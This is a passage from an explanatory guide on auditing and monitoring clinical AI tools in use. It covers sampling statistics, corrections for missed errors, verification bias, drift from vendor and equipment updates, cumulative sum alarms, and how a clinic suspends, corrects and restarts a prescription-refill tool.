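Many American hospitals doubt that they could assemble these records. In Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* (2025), only 22% of 182 hospital leaders were highly confident they could give regulators or payers a complete, auditable explanation of their AI within 30 days. High confidence meant a score of 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, according to Pennic (2025) in the trade publication HIT Consultant, and another 44% chose 1 or 2. High confidence ranged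 from 15% in organisations with one or two hospitals to 34% in the largest systems. For 41% of respondents, the main barrier was too little documentation from vendors, and 37% reported gaps in their own tracking of data inputs and model versions.

Black Book, a market research firm, ran the survey itself between 15 October and 8 November 2025 and names no outside sponsor. It published the results in a press release that also promotes its guide to AI governance. The firm does not explain there how it chose its respondents or how many people declined to answer. The 34% reported for the largest group also doesn't match any whole number of its 37 leaders, perhaps because some of them skipped the question.

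The survey measured confidence, but a clinic can test its actual ability in an afternoon by picking five renewals from two months ago and trying to find all the records for each. Black Book recommends a similar drill with a 30-day limit.

Other figures also suggest that many hospitals do not check their tools. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample of US hospitals in which 58.1% monitored AI after introducing it in 2024 and 47.4% did not evaluate its accuracy at that stage.

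### How many cases to check

Suppose the clinic audits n randomly chosen renewals and finds no errors. If the tool's true error rate were π, the chance of such a clean sample would be (1 − π)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for π gives the highest error rate that the clinic cannot rule out with 95% confidence, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

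People who monitor drug safety call the approximation the *rule of three*. With 300 clean cases, the limit is 1%, so the clinic can claim an error rate below 1% but not an error rate of zero. The rule also applies to subgroups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. If only 30 of the 300 patients have kidney disease, the limit for them is about 10%.

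The clinic can use the same reasoning to calculate how many cases it needs to review for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The hours are what the review would take if each chart takes five minutes.

| True error rate | Cases needed | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 12 |
| 1% | 299 | 25 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 50 |

Finding an error is much easier than measuring the error rate. If the clinic finds 6 errors in 300 renewals, its estimate is 2%, with a 95% interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. At 500 renewals a week, that is about 5 to 21 wrong renewals. The result is consistent with a vendor's claim of a 1% error rate, but the true rate could also be four times that.

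Narrowing the range quickly increases the number of cases an auditor has to review. *How many to sample?*, a paper on monitoring animal welfare, calculates sample sizes for a problem that occurs in 5% of cases. For an expected upper limit of 7.5% at 95% confidence, an auditor needs 312 cases. Lowering that limit to 6% takes 1,564 cases, and lowering it to 5.5% takes 5,711. A small practice will do better to accept a wide range and state it than to delay the audit until it can review enough cases for a narrow range.

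All these figures hold only for a random sample of everything the tool did, not for cases that staff remember or the vendor selects. Pettet, West and colleagues (2024), in *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, chose their cases soundly, taking a random subset of the urgent head scans that 44 British hospitals had sent to a company for remote reading. However, four of the seven authors work for the software's vendor. A clinic that accepts a vendor's help with an audit should control the sampling and the reference judgements itself.

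### Correcting for errors the auditor misses

An audit may also find no problems because the auditor overlooked them. When a study finds no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

Let s be the share of wrong outputs that the auditor recognises as wrong, and f the share of correct outputs that the auditor mistakenly calls wrong. If θ is the tool's true error rate, the rate the auditor reports will be on average:

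reported rate = s × θ + f × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a correction known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes this correction for missed errors with language models that grade other models' answers in mind, but it works equally well for a human auditor. If the refill clinic's auditor recognises 70% of errors and never raises a false alarm, a reported error rate of 2% means a true rate of about 2.9%. If the auditor finds no errors in 300 cases, the clinic can conclude only that the true rate is below 1.4%, rather than below 1%.

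False alarms instead inflate the estimated error rate, and they matter a great deal when errors are rare. If the same auditor also calls 1% of correct renewals wrong, a reported error rate of 2% corresponds to a true rate of about 1.4%. Having a second prescriber confirm each apparent error removes most false alarms and takes little work because there are few to check, but it doesn't recover the errors the auditor missed.

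To estimate s, the clinic can plant errors for the auditor to find, as it did for its prescribers. If s also came out at 0.6, with a range of 0.4 to 0.8, a reported rate of 2% would imply a true rate of 3.3%, with a range of 2.5% to 5% before allowing for sampling error in the audit. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because s − f is then small and a slight mistake in either value changes the result a lot.

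The clinic can also have two auditors read the same 300 renewals separately. Suppose each finds 6 errors and 4 of those are the same. The second auditor found two thirds of the first one's errors, so the second auditor's 6 errors are probably about two thirds of the total, which makes 9. This is still likely too low, because both auditors will tend to miss the errors that are hardest to spot.

### Weighting a sample of risky cases

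A purely random sample includes few of the patients the clinic worries about most. Of 300 randomly chosen renewals, about 30 would be for patients with kidney disease. The clinic could instead audit 150 renewals for patients with kidney disease and 150 for other patients.

It then has to weight the two results by each group's share of all renewals. Suppose the auditor finds 12 errors in the first group (8%) and 2 in the second (1.3%). Dividing 14 errors by 300 renewals would give 4.7%, which is far too high because the sample contains five times as many patients with kidney disease as it should. They account for 10% of the tool's work, so the correct calculation is:

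0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 1.3% ≈ 2%

The overall estimate is only slightly less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, and the clinic learns much more about the riskier group. But the clinic must record the rule it used to choose the cases, because nobody can work out the weights later without it.

The patient groups in an audit should reflect where the tool is likely to fail. *Beyond FDA Clearance* (2024) reports an audit of two commercial imaging products, one for brain bleeds and one for blood clots in the lungs. Both did worse for outpatients than for emergency patients or inpatients. The bleed detector found 92.2% of bleeds overall but 87.4% among outpatients, and the clot detector found 77.5% of clots in outpatients. The outpatient ranges were wide (58.8% to 85% for the clot detector), which suggests that a sample weighted towards outpatients would have been useful.

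### When only flagged cases get a second look

*Verification bias* arises when the tool's answer determines which cases get a confirming check. Suppose software reads 10,000 head scans, of which 500 show a bleed. It flags 450 of the bleeds, along with 450 scans that show none. If staff check only the 900 flagged scans, they will find 450 bleeds and no misses, so the software's detection rate will look like 100%. The other 50 bleeds are among the 9,100 unflagged scans, and staff would have to read about 540 of those for a 95% chance of finding even one.

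Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, studied a much larger set of 332,809 scans from 37 American radiology practices. The commercial software had flagged 13,569 scans, and radiologists checked 200 by hand. According to Flanders and colleagues, all 200 came from the flagged scans. A sample of flagged scans is good for studying false alarms, and Rohren and colleagues found that the odds of one were about seven times higher on scanners from one manufacturer. But the sample cannot be used to estimate how many bleeds the software missed in the other 319,240 scans.

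In some fields, the confirming test is too invasive or too slow to give everyone. Pathologists can generally confirm whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous only after a surgeon removes it, so studies tend to leave out the harmless-looking nodules that doctors monitor instead of removing, as *Integration of AI-driven ultrasound and molecular testing to improve diagnosis* explains. In breast screening, doctors may not discover a missed cancer until months later. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that 7 of 13 studies had linked negative screens to a cancer registry, while the other 6 counted only cancers that the screening had found.

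A clinic can avoid the problem by auditing random samples of both the cases that the tool passed and those it flagged, and weighting the two groups. For the refill tool, the sample has to include renewals that it completed alone, since prescribers have already read the ones it escalated. A hospital that stores its scans can also run a complete series through a closed product. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of three products with reports from two radiologists on 4,027 consecutive head scans from a Swedish hospital. Only one vendor disclosed that it had taken part, which limits the comparison's use to buyers.

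### When clinicians' responses change the outcome

Patient outcomes can be a misleading measure of a tool's accuracy, because clinicians may have acted on its output. Suppose software predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% chance of returning to hospital within a month. Nurses phone all 100 and sort out problems with their medicines, and only 18 return instead of the expected 30. The prediction may have been right and the calls may have kept some patients out of hospital, but the software will seem to have exaggerated the risk. If the vendor retrains it on these results, it may rate similar patients as low-risk, and the nurses will stop phoning them.

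If software predicts that a patient will not benefit from treatment and doctors withhold the treatment, the patient's decline makes the prediction look accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that a model can harm patients and still appear to perform well after deployment. It also shows that withdrawing a model because its measured performance is low can make patients worse off.

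Looking only at patients who received no extra care avoids some of the distortion, but clinicians did not choose those patients at random. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, show that a hospital can monitor such a tool by examining its performance among patients with similar characteristics. This works if the recorded characteristics account for which patients clinicians treated, or if any remaining bias in that choice stays the same over time. A small practice will struggle to verify either condition.

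Comparing outcomes before and after the tool arrived is weaker still, because staffing, treatment policies and the patients may also have changed. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* favours trials that randomly give some groups of clinicians access to the tool and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other groups' patients. A chain of clinics could do something similar by introducing a tool at randomly chosen sites first.

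The refill clinic can mostly avoid this problem. Its auditors ask whether a prescriber who had read the chart would have approved the renewal, which does not depend on whether a pharmacist later intercepted the tablets.

### Edits, overrides, complaints and incident reports

A clinic already collects some information about errors without an audit. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking override rates, alert volume, user response times and safety events. These signals take little effort to collect, but none of them measures the error rate.

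The number of edits and overrides depends on the reviewers as well as the tool. Under full review, the refill clinic's prescribers would refuse or change about 11 renewals a week. If that number fell to 5, the tool might have improved or the prescribers might have stopped reading. If the time they spent on each renewal had also fallen from two minutes to 20 seconds, the clinic should suspect the prescribers. It could check by auditing a few dozen of the renewals they had approved unchanged.

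Complaints mainly reveal errors that patients can see. A patient will phone about a missing prescription but may never learn that a dose was too high for their kidneys. Staff reports have a similar gap, because a nurse who notices a wrong dose may not know that software chose it.

AHRQ advises hospitals to add AI categories to their incident reporting systems, define what counts as an AI-related safety event, and give frontline staff a way to flag worrying outputs. The refill clinic could add three fields to its incident form: whether an AI tool was involved (with "don't know" as an option), which tool it was, and the renewal number. AHRQ also recommends comparing the tool's performance in practice with the vendor's figures. The clinic needs an audit to make that comparison.

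Dividing incident reports by renewals would not give an error rate. Drug-safety specialists have the same problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using those reports to classify how common a side effect is.

A single error report can be more useful than hundreds of audited cases without errors if it reveals an unknown kind of failure. Suppose a patient reports that the tool renewed a medicine the hospital had stopped. Staff can search the log for all renewals the tool made within a month after a patient left hospital and check those first. The cases they find through this search should stay out of the random sample, or they will inflate its error rate.

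### Language models as auditors

Reading thousands of reports by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models to do it. In the studies by Rohren and Flanders, the models read each radiologist's report, not the scan, and decided whether it described a bleed. This gave the researchers an answer to compare with the detector's.

The two groups got very different results. Rohren and colleagues' model, ChatGPT-4 Turbo, was almost always right about the 200 reports they checked. Flanders and colleagues tested nine models, and the best of the locally run ones identified 85% of the reports that described a bleed but wrongly flagged 28% of those that did not. The smallest did no better than chance. Much of the difference probably comes from the choice of reports, since Flanders and colleagues deliberately concentrated on cases where the detector and the language models disagreed. They also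 didn't instruct the models clearly enough to ignore bruising on the scalp, which the models often counted as bleeding inside the skull.

Flanders and colleagues' model performed poorly on difficult reports. An auditor that performed as poorly on ordinary ones would be nearly useless without correction. If 5% of reports described a bleed, it would flag about 31%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would bring this back to 5%, but only with exact values for the auditor's sensitivity (s) and false-alarm rate (f). If the clinic believed that the false-alarm rate was 26% when it was 28%, the corrected figure would be about 8%.

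Combining language models helped a little. Flanders and colleagues scored the commercial detector on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement with the reference and 0 is no better than chance. It scored 0.52 when GPT-4o alone supplied the reference and 0.57 when all nine models voted. The detector was the same in both cases, so a hospital that changed its language model between two audits could mistake a higher score for an improvement in the detector.

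Newer models probably read reports more accurately than these did, but they would still repeat the radiologist's mistakes. A clinic can use a language model to sort many outputs, as long as people also check a random sample of its classifications, including the cases it passed.

### An ensembled monitoring model for a closed product

In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues at Stanford tried to check a commercial brain-bleed detector using only its inputs and outputs. The US Food and Drug Administration had cleared the detector, but its design and training data were secret. The researchers trained five other image models to do the same task, using 18,370 scans from a public collection.

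For each new scan, the five models and the product independently decide whether there is a bleed. The more of the five that agree with the product, the more confidence a radiologist can have in its answer. Fang and colleagues call this an *ensembled monitoring model*. Once running, it doesn't need to be given the correct answers, so it can warn the radiologist while they are still reading the scan.

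They tested it on 2,919 stored scans with known answers:

| | Product right | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one model disagreed with the product in 454 of its 592 errors, or 77%. But at least one disagreed in 36% of the cases that the product got right, so a radiologist who reread every disputed scan would do a lot of unnecessary work. Judging from the counts, 532 of the 592 errors were missed bleeds, and all five models agreed with the product on 117 of those. Fang and colleagues warn that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence. Most of these cases involved very faint bleeds or features that looked like bleeding.

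To limit false alarms, Fang and colleagues set stricter thresholds for a warning. When the product reported no bleed, all five models had to disagree before the monitor issued one. The monitor's performance depended on how common bleeds were, and almost half of the test scans showed one, so the researchers recalculated the results for more realistic mixes. Where 5% of scans showed a bleed, checking the product's doubtful positive results raised their accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms in only 0.14% of cases. For negative results, accuracy rose by just 0.41%, with false alarms in 1.4% of cases. The monitor was therefore much better at catching the product's false positives than its missed bleeds, which are more dangerous.

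These gains assume that radiologists always correct a case once the monitor flags it. The measured catch rates for human reviewers make that optimistic.

A hospital would need labelled scans, engineers and powerful computers to build such a monitor. Performance levelled off after about 10,000 training scans, which is far more than most hospitals have labelled. The public collection's licence allows only academic and non-commercial use. A small practice could use the method only if someone else offered it as a service.

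### Evidence from live monitoring

Few studies have examined monitoring in everyday care. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 and found 628 distinct records, of which 18 studies met their criteria. Only some followed a tool in live use, while the rest examined silent trials, statistical methods, robustness or governance. The direct evidence came mostly from high-income countries and focused on radiology, where every scan already has a written report to compare with the software's answer.

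The studies that El Arab and colleagues reviewed show that monitoring can find real problems, such as false alarms linked to a scanner's manufacturer and images that never reached the right software. In one skin lesion service, consultants gave second readings and staff tracked patients who came back, which is a practical way to look for missed disease. But the review found no prospective trial of monitoring, so nobody has shown that one way of auditing protects patients better than another. It also left out preprints, regulators' databases and vendors' documents, which may contain further evidence. There is even less evidence on refill tools and other software that acts by itself than on imaging, so a clinic that audits one will have to rely largely on its own results.

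## Detecting changes and deciding when to stop

An audit measures the error rate only for the weeks it sampled. A refill tool that was wrong on 2% of renewals in March may be wrong on 6% in June, even if nobody at the clinic has changed it. Such a change over time in a tool's inputs, outputs or accuracy is called *drift*.

Hospitals have often gone long periods without checking for changes in their AI tools. In an interview for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, a chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre recalled that nobody was monitoring anything about five years earlier, and that the first remedy was to check each tool at least once a year. If the refill tool's error rate rose to 6% the day after a yearly check, the tool would make about 1,000 extra wrong renewals before the next check.

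### Four causes of drift

A tool's error rate can change for four main reasons:

- *A vendor update.* The vendor changes the model, a threshold or the instructions the model works from. For example, a new version of the refill tool might read the medication list differently.
- *New equipment or data feeds.* The laboratory starts to send kidney results in a different field, and the tool no longer finds them.
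- *A different patient mix.* The clinic takes on several care homes, and the share of requests from patients with kidney disease rises from 10% to 30%. If the tool is wrong on 8% of those requests and 1.3% of the rest, its overall error rate rises from 2% to 3.3%, although it is as accurate as before for each group.
- *Staff using the tool differently.* Staff stop typing results from scanned letters into the chart, or start giving the tool difficult requests that they used to handle themselves.

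The cause of a problem determines who can fix it. Only the vendor can undo its update, while the clinic can repair a data feed or retrain its staff. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, also separates vendor updates from local changes because they may need different monitoring.

The timing of a change in audit results often helps to identify its cause. An update or a new data feed usually produces a jump on a particular date, while a patient population tends to change slowly. A clinic should therefore keep a dated list of changes to its software, equipment, staffing and referrals, and compare it with the results.

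### When the images change and the AI does not

In the clearest documented case, researchers ran a commercial AI tool on mammograms of about 56,000 women whom a Scottish screening service had examined between 2016 and 2019. During that time, engineers upgraded the software on four of the service's five mammography machines. The AI stayed the same, but after the upgrade the share of women it would have recalled for further tests roughly tripled, from 8–13% a month to 24–39%. The first human reader's recall rate stayed in much the same range.

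*A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) reports that the upgrade had changed the sharpness of the images in a way hardly visible to the human eye. The researchers could identify the cause because engineers had upgraded the machines on different dates, and each machine's recall rate jumped after its own upgrade. A hospital can copy this by upgrading one machine first and comparing its AI results with those from the others.

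The AI vendor lowered the recall rate to 13% by setting separate thresholds for images from before and after the upgrade. Setting them required more than 16,000 local screening examinations, including those of 200 women with confirmed cancer. Even then, the AI would have recalled over twice as many women as the first human reader.

Imaging software upgrades are common. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 mammography machines in the United Kingdom and found between two and seven software versions in use for each model. They warn that manufacturers' release notes are not always comprehensive and that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade. An upgrade can also improve an AI model's performance. In *The impact of updated imaging software*, two research models for breast cancer diagnosis did better on images from the updated software and one did worse.

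*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in a silent trial of Google's AI at 12 London screening sites. The researchers deployed the AI in 2023 with a threshold they had set using data from 2016. At the two services that ran the sites, the AI would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The AI still ranked the images well from least to most suspicious, so the threshold was the main problem. Several of the researchers work for Google and could change the threshold, whereas a hospital that had bought the product would have had to ask the vendor.

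Kelly and colleagues relied mainly on the recall rate because it was available immediately. Screening found cancer in only 73 of the 9,266 women, too few to show within two weeks whether the AI was missing more cancers. A clinic can similarly monitor the refill tool by counting how many requests it renews, escalates or fails to process each week. The laboratory guide *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* also recommends watching for changes in how much data is missing. But these counts vary a good deal from week to week, and the tool can make more mistakes while renewing the same number of prescriptions.

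### Vendor updates, announced and silent

Radiologists at University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center found that an update could improve one function of a tool while changing another in a worrying way. Carey reports their study in *Opportunistic screening leads to AI performance discovery*. The software measures calcium in the heart's arteries, a sign of heart disease risk. The vendor replaced version 1.3 with version 1.4 across the hospital system and promoted the new version as better at diagnosis and at detecting stents. The radiologists ran both versions on the scans of 110 patients.

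The new version found 8 of 10 known stents, and the old version had found none. But in patients without stents, the average calcium score fell from 452.7 to 288.5. Nineteen cases moved to the minimal risk category, 18 from moderate and one from severe. A doctor who relied on the new scores might decide that some of these patients did not need treatment.

The study was a conference presentation, and Carey mentions no independent measurement of the calcium, so the lower scores are not necessarily wrong. But the radiologists preferred the old version in most cases and stopped relying on the new one. They could not simply go back to the old version, and were still discussing with the vendor what to do.

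That vendor had at least announced its update. Published cases of unannounced updates to clinical products are hard to find, but this is weak reassurance because a clinic may not notice one. *A Clinical Quality-Assurance Panel for Patient-Facing Black-Box Large Language Models in Healthcare* argues that local teams cannot reliably detect silent version changes in such models. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on Ambient AI Scribes* did notice a change in style, saying that an upgrade had made their scribe's notes more formal and less repetitive. They would be much less likely to notice if the scribe started leaving out slightly more.

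General-purpose language models have changed while keeping the same name. Zhang (2026), in *Same Name, Moving Target*, cites a test in which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions. That model is old and the task isn't clinical, but many medical products run on another company's language model. Unless the vendor has tied its product to a fixed version of that model, the product may change even if the vendor alters nothing.

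### Rerunning a reference set

A *reference set* is a fixed collection of past cases with agreed correct answers. The clinic runs it through the tool at the start and again after each update. The cases stay the same, so any difference in the tool's answers must come from the tool.

In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial tool that scores mammograms from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. They ran both versions on 117,709 past Norwegian screening examinations, more than any clinic could test. The new version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the old version.

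Of the 200 cancers found between screenings, the old version gave 45% the top score and the new version gave 44.5%. But 23 of these cancers had risen to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it. A hospital that compared only the totals would have missed these changes. The new version also gave the top score to 31.4% of the women whom radiologists had recalled unnecessarily, up from 25.2%.

The refill clinic could build a set of 300 requests from its silent trial, including the 40 or so that the tool got wrong. Suppose 14 of the tool's answers change after an update. A prescriber reads those 14 charts, which takes little more than an hour, and finds that the new version has corrected 9 errors and introduced 5. The update is an improvement overall, but if 2 of the 5 new errors involve blood thinners, the clinic may want its staff to handle such requests until the vendor fixes the problem.

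The clinic should run the set twice before the first update, because some tools give different answers to the same request. If the clinic chose cases because such a tool once got them wrong, the tool will seem to improve on them even if it hasn't changed. Staff also have to move all the dates in a stored case forward by the same amount, because a kidney test that was recent in March will look overdue in December.

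A clinic cannot run a reference set on some closed products. The product may accept only live patients, with no test account or way to submit an old case. Tools that talk to patients pose the same problem here as in a silent trial. Once the vendor replaces a version, the clinic has only the answers it saved from that version. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* therefore recommends that researchers keep a frozen set of representative outputs where possible, and clinics would benefit from doing the same.

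A vendor might agree to run the clinic's cases and return every answer, but the clinic would have to trust the vendor about which version it used. If the vendor refuses, the clinic can block transmission to the pharmacy and enter fictitious patients in its own record system, or it can audit more cases for a few weeks after each update.

A reference set also cannot detect changes in the images the AI receives. In the Scottish case, rerunning old mammograms would have given the same results as before, because the AI had not changed. Only new images from the upgraded machines could reveal the problem. The clinic therefore needs to keep auditing current cases as well.

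### The cumulative sum chart

Counting the errors found each week is the simplest way to monitor audits, but the count varies too much by chance to be much use. If the clinic audits 50 randomly chosen renewals a week and sets an alarm at three errors, a steady error rate of 2% will set it off in about 8% of weeks, or about four times a year. If the true rate rises to 6%, the alarm will still fail to go off in about 42% of weeks.

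A *cumulative sum chart* combines the evidence from one case to the next. The clinic keeps a running score that starts at zero. To detect a rise in the error rate from 2% to 6%, it updates the score after each audited renewal:

- If the renewal was wrong, add ln(6% / 2%) = ln(3) = 1.10.
- If the renewal was correct, subtract 0.042, because ln(94% / 98%) = −0.042.
- If the score would fall below zero, set it to zero.
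- If the score reaches 3, raise the alarm.

The amounts reflect how much more or less likely each result would be at the higher error rate. An error is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%, so it raises the score a lot. A correct renewal is only slightly less likely, so it takes 27 of them to cancel one error. The score cannot fall below zero, so a long run of good results does not delay an alarm when the tool gets worse.

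Suppose the score is at zero and an auditor finds an error, which raises it to 1.10. Eleven correct renewals lower it to 0.64, and a second error raises it to 1.74. After 12 more correct renewals and a third error, it stands at 2.34. Five correct renewals later, a fourth error takes it to 3.23 and the alarm goes off.

At a 6% error rate, the score would rise by an average of 0.027 per case without the floor, so it would take roughly 110 cases to reach the alarm threshold of 3 (3 / 0.027). The floor shortens this to about 93 cases on average.

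| Audits a week | Average time to alarm at 6% errors | Wrong renewals in that time | Average time between false alarms at 2% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Just under 2 weeks | About 56 | About 6 months |
| 10 | About 9 weeks | About 280 | Almost 3 years |

The clinic has to find the false-alarm rate by simulation because the threshold doesn't give it directly. A computer generates a long series of simulated audits with a 2% error rate, runs the chart on them, and records how many cases pass before the score first reaches 3. The average over thousands of repetitions is the number of cases between false alarms, which should be about 1,400 for this chart. Raising the threshold to 4 would make false alarms about a third as frequent, but the clinic would need about 130 cases to detect the rise to 6%.

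The simulation should also test what happens if the clinic's assumptions are wrong. An audit of 300 cases that finds a 2% error rate is compatible with a true rate of 3%. At that rate, the chart would raise an alarm about every 430 cases even if the tool had not changed. Missed errors also delay detection. If the auditor recognises only 70% of errors, the same chart takes about 190 cases to detect a rise to 6%, twice as long as if the auditor recognised them all.

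### Who may restrict or stop the tool

An alarm protects patients only if someone acts on it, and there is little published guidance for clinics on how to respond. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 reviews and found that they consistently recommended monitoring, but that action thresholds and corrective responses were "weakly standardised". *High Time for Pathology AI* proposes a warning threshold and a stop threshold, with temporary suspension when safety is at risk.

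The refill clinic could adopt the rules below. The triggers and deadlines are invented, and a clinic would have to adapt them to its staff and patients.

| Action | Trigger | Who may order it | How fast | What staff do instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tighten review | The chart reaches 3, or the vendor updates the tool | Any prescriber | The same day | Approve every renewal before release |
| Narrow the eligible patients | Errors cluster in one medicine or group of patients | The tool's clinical owner | Within one working day | Handle that group's requests by hand |
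| Suspend | A renewal seriously harms a patient, or the same dangerous failure appears twice | Any prescriber | Within an hour | Handle all requests by hand, the most urgent first |
| Withdraw | The vendor cannot fix the fault within 60 days, or the tool does worse than staff | The medical director | On a planned date, with the tool suspended until then | Hire staff or buy another product |

Any prescriber may suspend the tool, but only the medical director may restart it. A prescriber who finds a dangerous failure on a Saturday should not have to wait until Monday to reach a manager. That delay may seriously harm a patient, whereas a needless suspension adds some hours of work for the clinic.

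An alarm from the chart leads only to tighter review because it may be false. At 50 audits a week, the clinic should expect about two false alarms a year, and staff who had to suspend the tool each time might start to ignore the alarms. While prescribers approve every renewal, the clinic can audit another 100 recent cases, which should contain about 2 errors if the error rate is still 2%, or about 6 if it is 6%.

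The clinic should also compare the tool with the staff who would do renewals by hand if it were suspended. If they get 2% of renewals wrong, suspending a tool with a 6% error rate prevents 20 wrong renewals a week. If they are exhausted, get 5% wrong and send many others out late, suspending the tool helps patients very little. Reviewing the tool's work more closely or limiting it to a narrower group of patients may then be better, unless its errors are much more dangerous than the staff's.

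### Suspending the refill tool

Suppose the refill tool sends all 500 weekly renewals without prior approval, 100 each weekday, and the clinic audits 10 a day. One Monday, the vendor installs an update without telling the clinic. The new version sometimes treats a medicine as current after a hospital has stopped it, and the error rate rises to 6%.

On Wednesday of the following week, the auditor finds the fifth error in 76 cases and the score reaches 3.08. Four of the five errors are renewals of a medicine that the hospital had stopped. The alarm alone would only require tighter review, but the same dangerous failure has now appeared more than twice, so a prescriber suspends the tool.

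To suspend the tool, an administrator switches it off in the vendor's settings, disables its account in the record system, and then submits a test request to confirm that nothing goes out. Staff look for requests the tool started but didn't finish, since those patients may believe their medicine is on its way. The clinic replaces the tool's automatic message to patients with one that gives a realistic waiting time and a phone number for anyone about to run out of medicine.

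If each renewal takes three minutes by hand, 500 a week take 25 hours. The clinic no longer needs to audit the tool's new renewals, which saves about 4 hours. Staff sort requests by the date the patient's supply ends, but put requests for medicines that are dangerous to interrupt, such as those for epilepsy, first. For stable patients on low-risk medicines, a prescriber may be able to issue a short supply and do the full check later. A clinic that cannot cover the remaining 21 or so hours should arrange in advance for a pharmacist or a neighbouring practice to help.

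### Finding and correcting the wrong renewals

The clinic also has to deal with what the tool has already done. The last time the chart's score was zero is a reasonable estimate of when the trouble started. In this example, the score left zero on the second day after the update. When asked, the vendor confirms that it installed a new version that Monday. The tool has issued about 800 renewals since then, and about 48 of them are expected to be wrong.

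Reading all 800 charts at five minutes each would take 67 hours, so the prescribers start with the 90 renewals for patients who had recently been in hospital. This takes 7.5 hours, and they find that 36 of the renewals are wrong. They then read a random 150 of the other 710. At the tool's usual error rate, these should contain about 3 errors. If they find 9, the update has probably caused a second kind of failure and they need to read the rest.

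Staff cancel the 20 of the 36 wrong prescriptions that pharmacies have not yet handed over. They phone the 16 patients who have already received theirs, starting with those whose medicine could do the most harm. Each caller asks whether the patient has taken any of the tablets, tells them to stop if that is safe, and arranges a blood test or an appointment if necessary. The caller should also explain what went wrong. If a patient does not answer, someone has to keep trying, and the clinic needs a named person to decide when to send a letter or ask the pharmacy to help.

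Staff then correct the records, marking each wrong renewal as an error instead of deleting it so that a doctor who later sees the patient can tell what happened. The hospital or the pharmacy may have copied the wrong medication list and will need the correction too. If the record still lists the stopped medicine as current, the tool may renew it again next month, even after the vendor has repaired the fault.

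The same applies to other kinds of tool. If an AI scribe has been omitting allergies, correcting future notes leaves the old ones incomplete, and other clinicians will keep reading them. If imaging software has missed disease, someone has to reread the scans, and the patients who were given an all-clear are the ones who most need a call.

### Restarting the tool

Whether the vendor offers to restore the previous version or repair the new one, the clinic should test the tool before using it again. *High Time for Pathology AI* also recommends testing after significant changes. The clinic adds the renewals that went wrong to its reference set and runs the tool on the whole set. Then it restarts the tool in draft-only mode and has prescribers check the first 250 renewals. If the fault still affected 4% of renewals, about 10 of the 250 would be wrong, and the prescribers would be very unlikely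 to miss all of them.

Finally, the medical director signs a new hazard-log entry for the installed version, and the clinic resets the chart to zero. If the vendor cannot explain the fault, the clinic should be cautious about a clean result on the reference set, because the same failure may reappear in cases the set does not contain.

### Keeping staff in practice

The plan of 25 hours a week works only if prescribers can still do renewals quickly by hand. After two years with the tool, some will have joined the clinic and never done a renewal by hand there, and others will have forgotten which laboratory tests each medicine requires. If each renewal takes five minutes instead of three, the weekly work rises to 42 hours. Ong and colleagues describe a decline in unassisted colonoscopy performance, which suggests that prescribers may become less accurate as well as slower.

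The clinic could switch the tool off for one day a month and have staff handle that day's 100 requests by hand. This takes about 5 hours, and the work should rotate among the prescribers so that it doesn't always fall to the same experienced doctor. It also gives the clinic a measured time per renewal and, if someone audits the results, an error rate for manual renewals. The clinic needs both figures to judge whether suspending the tool would make patients safer.

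Some of these days should be unannounced, including one when the tool's administrator is away, because the clinic may find that nobody else knows the password.

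## What law, accreditation and contracts give the clinic

Many of the checks on the refill tool need the vendor's help, such as access to the log or notice of updates. Laws and accreditation programmes mostly set duties for the clinic and give it few rights against the vendor, so the clinic has to get most of the rights it needs from the contract.

### Duties of a clinic under the EU AI Act

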